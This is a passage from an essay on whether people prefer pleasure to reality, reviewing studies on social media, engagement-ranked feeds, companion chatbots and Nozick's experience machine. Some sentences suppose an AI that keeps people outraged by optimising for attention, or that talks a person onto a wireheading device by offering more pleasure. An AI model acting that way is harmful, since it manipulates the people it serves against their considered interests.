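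The economist Richard Thaler's story about cashew nuts, retold in Špecián's *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (2019), has the same weakness as evidence. Thaler's dinner guests ate half a bowl of nuts in five minutes and were spoiling their appetites, so he hid the bowl in the kitchen, and everyone was happy. According to the theory of revealed preference, he had taken away what they most wanted. If they had complained about the nuts while eating them, the theory would have implied only that they liked eating nuts and complaining. This seems absurd, and it is a good reason not to assume that every choice shows what a person most wants. But the guests gave up the pleasure of nuts for the pleasure of dinner, so the story doesn't show that they valued anything except pleasure.

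Paid commitments are harder to dismiss as signalling than stated values, because they cost money. The rickshaw drivers in Chennai who gave up a tenth of their earnings for an incentive to stay sober did more than say they wanted to be sober. Yet a driver might have done it for his children, or because he expected sober evenings to be more pleasant. To show that people put ideals above pleasure, a study would have to find them paying to avoid something they expected to make them happier overall.

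Petr Špecián is suspicious of long-term aims such as living a healthy, hard-working life. He thinks people may profess them mainly to impress potential friends and partners, and that a government that steers people towards such aims may be serving the flattering image they present to others. The drivers' payments are some evidence that this doesn't apply to everyone.

He also discusses John Beshears and colleagues' list of signs that a choice may not show what a person really wants. The signs are that the choice is passive, is complicated, trades the present against the future, involves something the person has little experience of, or follows marketing. A decision about permanent wireheading would be complicated, affect the person's whole future and concern an experience they had never had. By these standards, even a real decision to accept or refuse it would be doubtful evidence of what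 the person wants.

Experience doesn't straightforwardly fix this. Špecián points out that a wine expert ranks wines differently from a beginner partly because wine tastes different to her, so she isn't just a beginner with more information. Similarly, we may not be able to infer from a heroin user's choices what someone who has never used heroin would choose if they knew how it felt.

### Paying to be rid of TikTok

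Social media are a popular pleasure that researchers can ethically pay people to give up, unlike drugs. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw would later set a real offer, which a student would receive only if it was at least the amount they had named. Students therefore did best by answering honestly, because a student who needed $40 but asked for $60 could miss a $50 offer she would have accepted.

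Students who used TikTok wanted to be paid an average of $55 to quit alone, and those who used Instagram wanted $47. About 90 percent put a positive value on keeping their accounts. By the usual reasoning, these students want social media.

Then the researchers offered to switch off the accounts of everyone taking part at the student's university, including the student's own. TikTok users would *pay* an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would prefer their campus without the platform. Students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone even more, and 83 percent of them would pay something for that. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted gone, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of the Instagram users and 40 percent of the TikTok users. The researchers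 also asked about a maps app for comparison, and only 5 percent of people wanted a world without it.

What students would pay for doesn't perfectly match what they said. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, but 60 percent would pay to remove it from campus for a month. For Instagram, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 percent would pay. A month on one campus isn't the same as the whole world, and college students aren't typical of everyone. But the TikTok figures are the opposite of what we would expect if people condemned social media to look good and stopped when money was involved.

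Most of the students who felt trapped were on Instagram because their friends were, not for pleasure. They also didn't stay off it on principle, so these findings favour neither pleasure nor ideals as an explanation of people's choices.

Even if the streets emptied once experience machines were easy to get, that wouldn't show that everyone preferred them. Suppose a woman's life is worth 20 points to her without friends, each of her ten friends adds 8, and a wire would be worth 60. With all her friends around, her life is worth 100 and she refuses the wire. When five have gone onto wires, her life is worth 60 and she is indifferent. When a sixth goes, it is worth 52, so she follows. She ends up with 60 points where she once had 100, but an economist who counted only purchases would conclude that she had preferred the wire all along. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people who join a platform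 early usually benefit from it, while a growing share of those who join later are caught in this kind of trap. If wires went on sale, the first purchases would therefore be better evidence of what people prefer than the last.

### What holds people's attention

Social media companies learn from smaller choices, such as which posts people reply to, repost or linger over. Edelman describes these engagement measures as sums of revealed preferences. If these choices revealed a preference for pleasure, a feed built from them should be pleasant to read.

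In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's feed on 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked how each tweet made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see more like it.

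The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets vary), and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that people come back to what makes them feel good. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, and this was the only one of the study's five main predictions that failed. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend longer on the site when it ranks their feed this way.

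People's clicks do differ from their stated wishes, as cynics about stated preferences expect. But the clicks led to strong feelings, including plenty of anger, and not just to pleasure. A rat may similarly press a lever without enjoying it. An AI that tried to give people what they "really" want, and inferred it from their attention, might keep them continually outraged.

Users may have told researchers they didn't want the angry tweets only because liking them is embarrassing. Their stated wishes weren't especially high-minded, though. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more of what the users already agreed with.

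### Simulated company

Chatbots that play the part of a friend or lover are closer to Nozick's experience machine than to wireheading, because they offer the appearance of a relationship. If people choose them over human company, their choice would seem to show that feeling loved matters more than actually being loved.

What someone's use of a chatbot reveals about their preferences depends on what they give up for it. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening in an empty flat has chosen it over silence, which doesn't show whether he would choose it over his wife. Someone who chats for an hour and then goes out with friends hasn't replaced them with it. Beliefs also matter, since a user who thinks the chatbot really cares about him may want exactly what opponents of the experience machine want but be mistaken that the chatbot provides it.

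The method that Bursztyn and colleagues used on TikTok could separate these cases. Researchers could ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up a chatbot for four weeks, and then how much if a good friend visited twice a week during that time. A lonely user's price should fall sharply. If it hardly moved, the user would be getting something from the chatbot that the friend didn't supply, such as constant admiration or freedom from listening to anyone else's troubles. Only the second result would suggest that the user prefers pleasure to real company, and even then the user might value both.

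### When nobody is watching

If people refuse pleasure only to impress others, they should accept it in private. One choice that Benjamin and colleagues gave the Denver patients comes close to testing this. In it, you are driving alone to see your favourite musician, minutes before the concert starts, when a truck hits a parked car, does about $500 of damage and drives off. You are the only witness. You can drive on, or call the police, wait half an hour and perhaps miss the whole concert.

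About 72 percent said they would call the police, but most of them expected that calling would make them happier. Only 7 percent of the whole group would call despite expecting to be happier at the concert, while 12 percent would go to the concert despite expecting to be happier if they called. The result gives little support to the idea that people sacrifice happiness for duty. It also fits the signalling theory badly, since some people admitted they would drive away. The choice was private only in the story, because the patients knew that researchers would read their answers.

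Real anonymous gifts avoid that problem. A man who leaves £50 in an envelope for a neighbour in difficulty and tells nobody gets no admiration for it. A hedonist will say that he gave the money to get a warm feeling. He may well have had one, but, like the father who buys life insurance, he needn't have acted for the sake of the feeling. A defender of the signalling theory can say that habits of generosity formed in public carry over into private, or that the man half expected the neighbour to guess. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to offer him the warm feeling without his having to give the money.

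Having children is a bigger sacrifice, but harder to interpret. Parents give up sleep, money and free time for years, and surveys disagree about whether they end up less happy than other people. Even if they do, that alone wouldn't show that they chose children over happiness, because many probably expected children to make them happier, and some had children by accident or because their families wanted grandchildren. People also can't have children in secret, so a desire for status or approval could also explain the decision.

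The daily work of looking after a child is harder to explain as signalling. Hardly anyone sees a father get up at three in the morning for a baby who won't remember it. If he gets up only to avoid guilt or the noise, he should be just as willing to take a pill against guilt, put in earplugs and leave the baby crying.

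## What people say about the experience machine, and why

Most researchers who have asked people whether they would choose a lifetime of bliss have used some version of Robert Nozick's experience machine.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that "superduper neuropsychologists" could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose your experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose more. While inside, you would think it was all real. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. In 1989 Nozick changed this to a single choice for life, with machines supplied by trustworthy aliens.

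Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and he took this to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, sets out the most plausible form of the argument. If people would choose reality even after setting aside their duties to others, the best explanation is that they care about reality for its own sake. And if nearly everyone does, the best explanation is that reality is good for people in itself. A hedonist can reject the inference from what people care about to what is good for them. But even if that inference fails, the refusals may still be evidence about what people want, which is what the argument for wireheading is about.

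### Waking up inside the machine

Perhaps people would rather keep the life they have than swap it for any other, real or not. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Felipe De Brigard did this in 2010 with undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. In his story, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a simulation. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes his apology: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." You can go back to your real life, or stay in the machine and forget the conversation.

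De Brigard varied what he told groups of 24 students about the real life awaiting them outside the machine. Of those told nothing about it, 54 percent chose reality, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual.

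Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives everyday evidence for it. In one study, researchers gave students a randomly chosen reward for filling out a survey, either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, but only about 10 percent swapped. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60 percent preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6 percent wanted the one that other customers had.

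People may refuse the machine because they weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose a woman's present life is worth 50 points to her and the machine would give her one worth 90. If losing her present life counts double, she feels she would be giving up 100 points for 90, so she refuses. Now suppose she is already in the machine, with a life worth 50, and reality would give her one worth 90. She refuses to leave for the same reason, so she could turn down Nozick's offer without caring about reality at all.

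De Brigard's results fit this explanation only in part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 percent as evidence of status quo bias without mentioning that these students would have been going to prison, which almost anyone would avoid. Among students told nothing about their real life, about half gave up everything familiar for it, a far higher rate than for the mugs and chocolate. But there were only 24 students in that group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters.

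*A Response to Experience Machine* credits De Brigard with removing the worry about abandoning other people. Basil Smith disagreed, because somebody who leaves the machine loses the only friends and family they have ever known. In 2011 he surveyed people from two countries, not all of them students. When going back to reality meant starting a new life, 71 percent said they would stay in the machine. They may have been clinging to the familiar, but they may also have been unwilling to give up particular people, even simulated ones. It isn't obvious that this unwillingness is a bias, since a mother who won't exchange her son for a more entertaining boy is turning down pleasure but not making a mistake.

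De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But real people control the other characters in Second Life, so its users haven't given up real company.

### Distrust, duties and disgust

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, asked people for their reasons. On one day in August 2012, he handed out forms to four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, ticked an answer and briefly explained it. Only 16 percent of the 79 students who read about Nozick's 1974 machine would plug in, which left 66 to explain why they would not.

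Of these refusals, 34 percent rested on something the scenario had ruled out, such as distrust of the machine or responsibilities to others. Weijers thought another 10 percent had imagined too much, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, since artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections to the machine. Excluding both groups anyway leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74 percent still refuse. This estimate is rough, because some people who accepted may also have misread the scenario, and the reasons people write down aren't always their real ones.

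Weijers then rewrote the scenario to prevent these reactions. In the final version, Boris is a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his happiest experiences in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other. Participants had to assume the machine always works, ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and say what would be best for Boris. In this version, 54.5 percent chose the machine.

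In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down the difference between this result and the answers to Nozick's scenario. Improving the wording raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added 12 more. An earlier pair of surveys found a similar effect from dividing the past: 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for Boris when his past was divided, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it wasn't. So attachment to the status quo probably has some influence, but it seems to explain much less than half of the refusals.

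People probably can't ignore their duties just because a form asks them to. One philosopher in a later survey wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Buscicchi also describes an experiment in which Sven Nyholm asked 182 undergraduates about a doctor called Richard, who feels satisfied with his work though it sometimes upsets him. Some read that Richard worked in a Red Cross hospital and others that he worked in a Nazi death camp, but the description of his feelings was the same. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi. People who think plugging in is selfish may similarly underrate how good the machine would be for the person inside.

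This is a problem for anyone using the surveys to find out whether wireheading would be good for people. It matters less for finding out whether people would choose it, because a woman who refuses for her children's sake has shown something about what she wants. Even someone who cares only about the total pleasure in the world might refuse, since she could stay out and persuade two other people to plug in. An AI that took care of everyone would remove that reason, but not necessarily the mother's wish to bring up her own children.

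Buscicchi suspects that some people refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant, much as others put off going to the dentist. He cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues in which people tended to choose the answers they found pleasant to consider, even when the questions were ethical or mathematical. But someone doing mathematics presumably enjoys an answer because she thinks it is right. Similarly, a man may hate the thought of the machine because he doesn't want to leave his friends.

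Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tried to make the offer less repellent. In their study, 29 percent of people accepted a short version of the machine, and 53 percent accepted a pill instead. Some of the increase may come from removing the tank and electrodes. But the pill also changes how people feel without replacing the world they see, so they could take it and still have dinner with their real friends. We can't tell how much of the 24-point increase comes from each difference.

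The following table shows how many people still refused as researchers changed the offer.

| Offer | Chose reality or refused | What makes the figure hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% | Distrust, duties, the tank and attachment to one's present life |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | 71% | Mostly the same worries |
| Leaving the machine for an unknown real life | 54% | Attachment now favours the machine, and the sample is tiny |
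| Hindriks and Douven's pill | 47% | People who take it keep the real world |
| The machine for Boris | 45% | The choice is for a stranger, and duties may still influence it |

### Do philosophers answer any better?

If people refuse the machine because the scenario confuses them, philosophers should be confused less often, since they are trained to think about strange cases. Guido Löhr tested this in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2018) by giving several versions of the scenario to philosophers and to other people. The philosophers contradicted themselves across versions almost as often as the others did. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others ignored a condition of the scenario or added one of their own; one philosopher, for example, objected that his or her girlfriend would be sad.

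This is some evidence against the claim that reflection would remove the bad reasons for refusing. Philosophers have had more practice at this kind of reflection than almost anyone, but it seems to have helped them very little. They may even have acquired an extra bias, since their textbooks long presented the machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism. An AI could extrapolate people's values much further than a philosophy degree does, but the survey doesn't indicate where they would end up.

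### When reality costs nothing

Richard Rowland, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone can choose the machine for Boris and still think reality is valuable, because they may think so much extra pleasure is worth more. To test this, Rowland told 81 online workers that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and out of it, and 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

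Rowland's form had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist should give. But only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that they would have ticked such a box. A more serious objection is what Buscicchi calls the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters. If both lives are equally pleasant, you should still choose the real one, because you lose no pleasure by doing so and there is a small chance that reality matters too.

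Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't measure how much. The beekeeper Nora's choice, for example, depended on how much she cared about living bees compared with pleasure. She would give the same answer whether she valued the bees at one point or a thousand, but if she valued them at only one, an AI could easily change her mind by offering a wire that gave more pleasure.

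### A machine with no simulated life

None of the offers described so far is wireheading. Boris's machine gives him adventures, and he seems to strive for goals and sometimes even feels grief. A person who wants adventure might choose that life but turn down a wire that supplied only a feeling.

The machine also has to deceive its users thoroughly, which a wire does not. Christopher Belshaw observed that people who know they are nothing special would find it odd if they suddenly seemed to be rushing up mountains or rivalling Proust, so the machine would have to alter their minds drastically. Ben Bramble worried that the person who wakes up inside might not be you. Even a hedonist could refuse on those grounds, since you can't enjoy somebody else's life. A wire wouldn't need to erase any memories, so this kind of refusal isn't evidence about wireheading.

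Inglis argued that the usual experience machines are poor tests of hedonism because they might let their users go on pursuing truth, beauty or philosophy. Inglis instead described a pure pleasure machine that gives every sentient being a constant high like that of heroin. Only 5.3 percent of participants at a Chinese university said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

This is close to what denisbider proposed, and only 5.3 percent of participants favoured it. But that doesn't show that the rest would refuse a wire for themselves. Someone might gladly accept one and still object to putting every other person and animal on wires. The participants may also have pictured the high as boring or squalid. Nor can we tell how much people value a simulated life by comparing the 5.3 percent with Boris's 54.5 percent, because the country, the question and the number of users also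 differed. A better study would offer some people a machine and others a wire, for their own use only, and keep everything else the same.

Smith objected that someone filling in a survey form can't get into the state of mind of a person who really faces such a decision. Buscicchi answers that this may be an advantage, because calm people judge better. Calm does seem helpful for predicting what people would want on reflection, but the surveys record first reactions, and a student who spends a few minutes on a form in a lecture theatre hasn't reflected much.

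### Would people accept if nobody minded?

If people refuse the machine for show, they should accept it more often when their answers are anonymous. Weijers told his students that their answers were anonymous and had nothing to do with their grades, and 84 percent of those who read Nozick's scenario still refused. This counts against the idea that most of them were deliberately trying to look good. But he had no comparison group that signed their names, so we can't tell whether anonymity changed anyone's answer.

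Researchers could also hide individual answers completely. They could show half the participants four harmless statements, such as "I have been to Spain", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "I would accept permanent bliss from a wire". If the first group averaged 2.1 true statements and the second 2.5, about 40 percent of people would accept the wire. If only 16 percent accepted when asked directly, embarrassment might account for the 24-point difference. None of the surveys described here used this method.

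Another test is to have people choose for someone else. Advising a stranger to plug in is little evidence of whether you would abandon your own friends, so it should be less embarrassing than plugging in yourself. As signalling predicts, acceptance rose when Weijers's participants chose for a stranger, and *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. But the rise was only 12 points, and more than half of the participants still chose reality for a stranger who had no past in the machine. Signalling may not explain the whole rise, because people may also weigh risks more coolly for someone else, or care less about leaving a stranger's friends than about leaving their own.

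Two surveys that Weijers ran with American adults come closest to removing the stigma. In the first, 140 people imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. In the scenario, they had tried the machine before and knew that it worked, and it would free them from illness. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42 percent said they should accept. In the second, another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 percent said they should accept.

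Signalling could explain the increase, since it would be hard to feel ashamed of doing what everyone you love has already done. But these people had also lost everyone they might have stayed for, and Weijers himself took the result to show how little people value reality without their families. The 32 percent who still refused are more informative, because they thought it best to stay even though they had no friends or relatives left to impress and no prospect of seeing any of them again. The answers to Inglis's question would be even harder to explain by stigma within the story, since everyone in that future is on the machine.

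A survey could separate shame from loss by leaving the friends where they are, as in the question suggested for Ruth. Half the participants would read that their friends would think just as well of them if they plugged in, and the other half that their friends would despise them for it. If both groups refused equally often, it would be hard to maintain that people refuse in order to keep their friends' respect.

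### How much an anonymous refusal should count

Suppose Mia refuses the machine, and we start by giving equal odds to two explanations. Either she values something other than pleasure, or she would like the machine and refuses only to make a good impression. The following probabilities are invented. If she values something else, she has a 95 percent chance of refusing, whether or not the form has her name on it. If she is signalling, the chance is 90 percent when the form has her name on it and 50 percent when it is anonymous.

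By Bayes's theorem, the probability that Mia has a real value after an anonymous refusal is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.66.

The unsigned refusal raises the probability that the person is sincere from 50 to 66 percent. A signed refusal would have raised it only to 51 percent, because a person who was signalling would have been nearly as likely to give one as a sincere person.

But if Mia is deceiving herself, anonymity makes much less difference, because she believes she would refuse and says so even in private. If a signaller has an 80 percent chance of refusing anonymously, rather than 50 percent, Mia's refusal raises the probability that she isn't signalling only from 50 to 54 percent.

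Mia may also have refused out of distrust or attachment to the familiar. Suppose we begin with probabilities of 40 percent for a real value, 40 percent for deliberate signalling and 20 percent for one of these other causes, and suppose the other causes would lead her to refuse 90 percent of the time. After an anonymous refusal, the probabilities are 50, 26 and 24 percent. A real value is now almost twice as likely as signalling, but no more likely than the other two explanations combined.

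We can apply the same reasoning to a whole survey. Suppose everyone either has a real value or is signalling, and let *v* be the proportion with a real value. If signallers refuse half the time when they are anonymous, Weijers's figure of 84 percent implies that

0.95*v* + 0.50(1 − *v*) = 0.84,

so *v* is about 76 percent. If signallers deceive themselves and refuse 80 percent of the time, *v* falls to about 27 percent. The same survey could therefore come from a mostly sincere population or a mostly self-deceived one, and handing out more anonymous forms would not tell us which.

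The experiment in Munich, where people became more confident about a test when they expected to persuade interviewers, suggests a way to test whether people talk themselves into refusing a wire in order to seem loyal. Researchers could tell half of their participants that they will soon earn money by convincing strangers that they are loyal friends. Beforehand, all participants would privately say whether they would accept a wire, and they would be paid the same whatever they answered. If people do talk themselves into refusing, the half expecting to persuade should refuse more often. An increase of 4 to 6 points, like the one in Munich, would leave most of the refusals unexplained, though a short experiment might not reproduce the effect of trying to seem loyal for a lifetime.

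## Real relationships and real achievement

Surveys can measure how many people would refuse a life of nothing but bliss, but not whether they are right to. They may be right because such a life leaves out friends and accomplishments, which may be good for people in themselves as well as for the pleasure they bring. If so, a wireheaded life could feel better than any other and still be bad. Someone who thought friendship was good in itself would also have a reason to refuse wireheading on reflection, and learning more about pleasure wouldn't remove that reason.

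### What Nozick thought the machine left out

Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of his experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Calling a person in the tank a blob is an exaggeration. A brave woman is still brave while she sleeps, because of what she would do if she woke to find the house on fire, and she would presumably still be brave on her first night in the tank. It is much harder to say whether she would still be brave after forty years in which nothing has really threatened her or anyone near her. The wish for a deeper reality is the weakest of the reasons for staying out of the tank, since chess is entirely man-made and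 few people would say that a chess player has wasted her life because of that.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever its user would have produced. A doctor who used it would get her cure for malaria without having to discover it. He was most disturbed that such machines live our lives for us. denisbider's AI, which masters the environment on everyone's behalf, would be a result machine for all of humanity.

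In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick added that we want to share reality with other people. He imagined everyone in one tank, sharing a coordinated illusion, and found this less objectionable than being alone in a tank, but still objectionable. He did not object to short visits to the machine. He also claimed that we want connection with reality because it is important, and that it is important even if we don't want it. If he is right, better-informed people should still want it.

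### The deceived businessman

A person might refuse the machine because of the tank and the electrodes, but Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman has neither. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) retells the example from Kagan's 1998 book *Normative Ethics*. Two businessmen die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One of them was right, but the other man's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the company would soon go bankrupt. The two lives felt exactly the same from the inside. If the first man's life was better for him, something other than experience makes a life go well.

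Unlike someone in a tank, the deceived man actually went to work and talked to his wife. He was wrong mainly about what other people felt and what they did when he wasn't there.

Weijers thinks the example is unfair to hedonists. It has the freebie problem, since people can choose the honest life without giving up any pleasure. It is also hard to believe, because a wife who had stopped loving her husband would probably hug him less warmly. And readers know about the affair and can't ignore it when they picture his happiness.

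Weijers therefore describes a kinder deception. Jenny and Fred are atheists, and Jenny's favourite pastime is discussing the arguments against religion with him. Fred secretly converts to an obscure faith. He keeps up the conversations because she enjoys them, and his new religion, which celebrates marriage, makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny never finds out and is happier than she would have been otherwise. Weijers compares her with a second Jenny, whose husband takes up an online game instead and never deceives her, but whose marriage is less happy.

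The first Jenny's life is easy to prefer, but that may be partly because Fred loves her. Suppose instead that he felt nothing for her and had learned from a manual how to please her so well that she was just as happy. Anyone who now has doubts about her life is giving some weight to whether Fred loves her, not only to how loved she feels.

Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes two theories that disagree about such cases. Suppose you strongly want other people not to deceive you. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about the parts of your life that you can detect by introspection, so it is enough for you to believe that nobody is deceiving you. The Success Theory counts all your preferences about your own life, so you are worse off if that belief is false. But on the Success Theory, being deceived is bad only for people who care about it, so a man who wanted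 a pleasant home and didn't mind whether his wife loved him would have lost nothing.

### What a friendship needs

Suppose Ruth's wire could also give her the feeling of being with her brother. Her actual brother remembers the summer they sank a dinghy and notices that she goes quiet when she is worried about money, and she knows similar things about him. If she broke her wrist, he would take over the sanding. The feeling from the wire would stay the same, because it doesn't respond to what happens to her.

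Friendship seems to require another person, knowledge of each other, and care that responds to what happens to the friend. A hired companion could meet the first requirement and, after a few years, the second. But if he never comes back once the money stops, he did not meet the third, because he was responding to the money.

Kraut (2024) thinks that all goods are experiences, though pleasure is only one of them. Theunissen points out that on this view it makes no difference to the quality of your life whether your friends actually care for you, or whether anyone reads the work you spent your best years on. Hedonism has the same implication. Hedonists can accept this, but then they have to say that the two businessmen's lives went equally well.

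These requirements don't rule out simulations as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions a more palatable machine, whose users make genuine choices and communicate in a common virtual world. Ruth and her brother could restore a virtual boat there, argue about the varnish and know each other as well as before, though the wood and the sea would not be real.

### What counts as an achievement

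The deceived businessman also died believing that he had built a successful company. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory of why accomplishments matter from her book *Achievement* (2015). She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product need not be worth anything. Standing on top of Everest does nobody any good, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay achieved something great by climbing it. A passenger who arrives by helicopter reaches the same spot without achieving anything, because riding there is easy.

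Difficulty depends on the person, so tying his shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Competence means, roughly, knowing what you are doing. Success need not have been likely, so a runner who narrowly beats a strong field still deserves credit.

Bradford explains why difficulty, which people usually avoid, would make something good. Her explanation is a form of perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good for people. Difficult activities exercise the will, and competent ones exercise reason. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that using both together is worth more than using each separately. Climbing a mountain, for example, would be worth more than lifting weights in the morning and doing an easy crossword in the afternoon.

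The theory seems to recommend washing clothes by hand. Bradford replies that people do choose to do things the hard way, since they bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. Washing clothes by hand would have some value, but people usually have more valuable things to do.

The review raises the harder case of a poet who writes superb short poems in effortless bursts of inspiration. Nearly everyone else would find them difficult to write, but the value of an achievement is supposed to come from the actual exercise of will, and she hardly uses hers. Most people would still be proud to have written the poems, so difficulty is probably only part of what people value in their accomplishments. This doesn't support wireheading, because a wirehead writes no poems.

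On Bradford's definition, some users of an experience machine could achieve things. A player who spends hours solving a real chess problem set by the machine has achieved something, even in a tank. She hasn't if the machine just gives her the sensation of having found a brilliant move, because she hasn't done anything competently. The pill in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* supplies the joy of discovery without a difficult process or a discovery.

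Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, mentions another standard example, in which a woman dies falsely believing that she has succeeded in an important project. She has no achievement in Bradford's sense, because there is no product. Yet she used her will and reason as fully as if she had succeeded, so it isn't clear why perfectionism should count her failure as a large loss. Someone who thinks it is a large loss must care about the project itself.

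### Do these judgments only track pleasure?

In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein (2000) accepts that people want more than happiness but denies that this refutes hedonism. He thinks Nozick used "matter" in two senses. Rain may matter to you in the sense that you hope it won't fall, but that hope doesn't make the weather part of your well-being. He imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave smoking for its own sake, though they get no pleasure from it and refuse a cure. Smoking wouldn't be good for these people, he argues, however widespread the desire.

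The example shows that a nearly universal desire can be a bad guide to what is good for people. But a chemical produced that desire, so Silverstein needs another explanation for the desire for reality. He draws on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who held, like reinforcement hedonists, that happiness strengthens whatever desires lead to it. On Silverstein's account, people learn that deception nearly always ends in suffering, and that those who think only about their own happiness tend not to find it. So they grow up wanting real friends and true beliefs. These desires normally serve them well, but they are a bad guide when someone offers a machine in which deception never hurts.

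All of this could be true of the girl who came to love bees through happy afternoons with her grandfather, and she would still want bees. Silverstein doesn't deny this, and he says it is good that people want to stay connected to reality, even though the machine would give them better lives. His argument therefore supports the claim that bliss is good for people, but he concedes much of what opponents of that claim say about whether people want bliss.

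Silverstein may also have the relation between deception and suffering backwards. Thomas Nagel argued in his essay "Death" (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Suppose the businessman had learned about the affair after thirty happy years. If he had cared only about how those years felt, he would have no reason to grieve over them. Most people in his position would feel that they had lost the past as well as the future. A hedonist could answer that the pain comes first, as it does in a baby who cries when its mother leaves the room, and that the concern for real love develops later. That is possible, but Silverstein would need to show it.

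He then claims that all our desires point towards happiness and that only hedonism explains why. But Butler had already given another explanation, which is that people enjoy getting what they want.

A related reply is that believing reality matters is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the hedonist's best line of defence. A reader who keeps checking how much she is enjoying a novel can't become absorbed in it, so she will probably get more pleasure if she thinks reading is worthwhile for other reasons. Rawlette (2010) adds that a thought experiment's instructions don't always change our intuitions. People told to ignore a machine's practical drawbacks may still be influenced by them, and may feel less negative about the machine if the story includes details that remove those drawbacks.

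However, a belief can be both useful and true. Believing that ice is slippery, for example, is useful mostly because ice is slippery. And if safe wireheading existed, the belief that reality matters would stop people from getting the greatest pleasure available, so a hedonist would have to advise them to give up that belief. The encyclopedia describes the dispute as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine.

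In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) defends hedonism by comparing two whole lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and witty, and enjoys it all. Q has been in a machine since birth and has exactly the same experiences. Crisp admits that most people will recoil from the idea that P and Q are equally well off, then tries to weaken that reaction. Among other things, he suggests looking at human accomplishments from a god's point of view. Writing *War and Peace* seems a small thing beside creating the universe, he says, while enjoyment doesn't lose its value in this way. But a god might also feel pleasures far greater than ours. If that wouldn't make our pleasures worthless, then the comparison with creating the universe doesn't make Tolstoy's novel worthless either.

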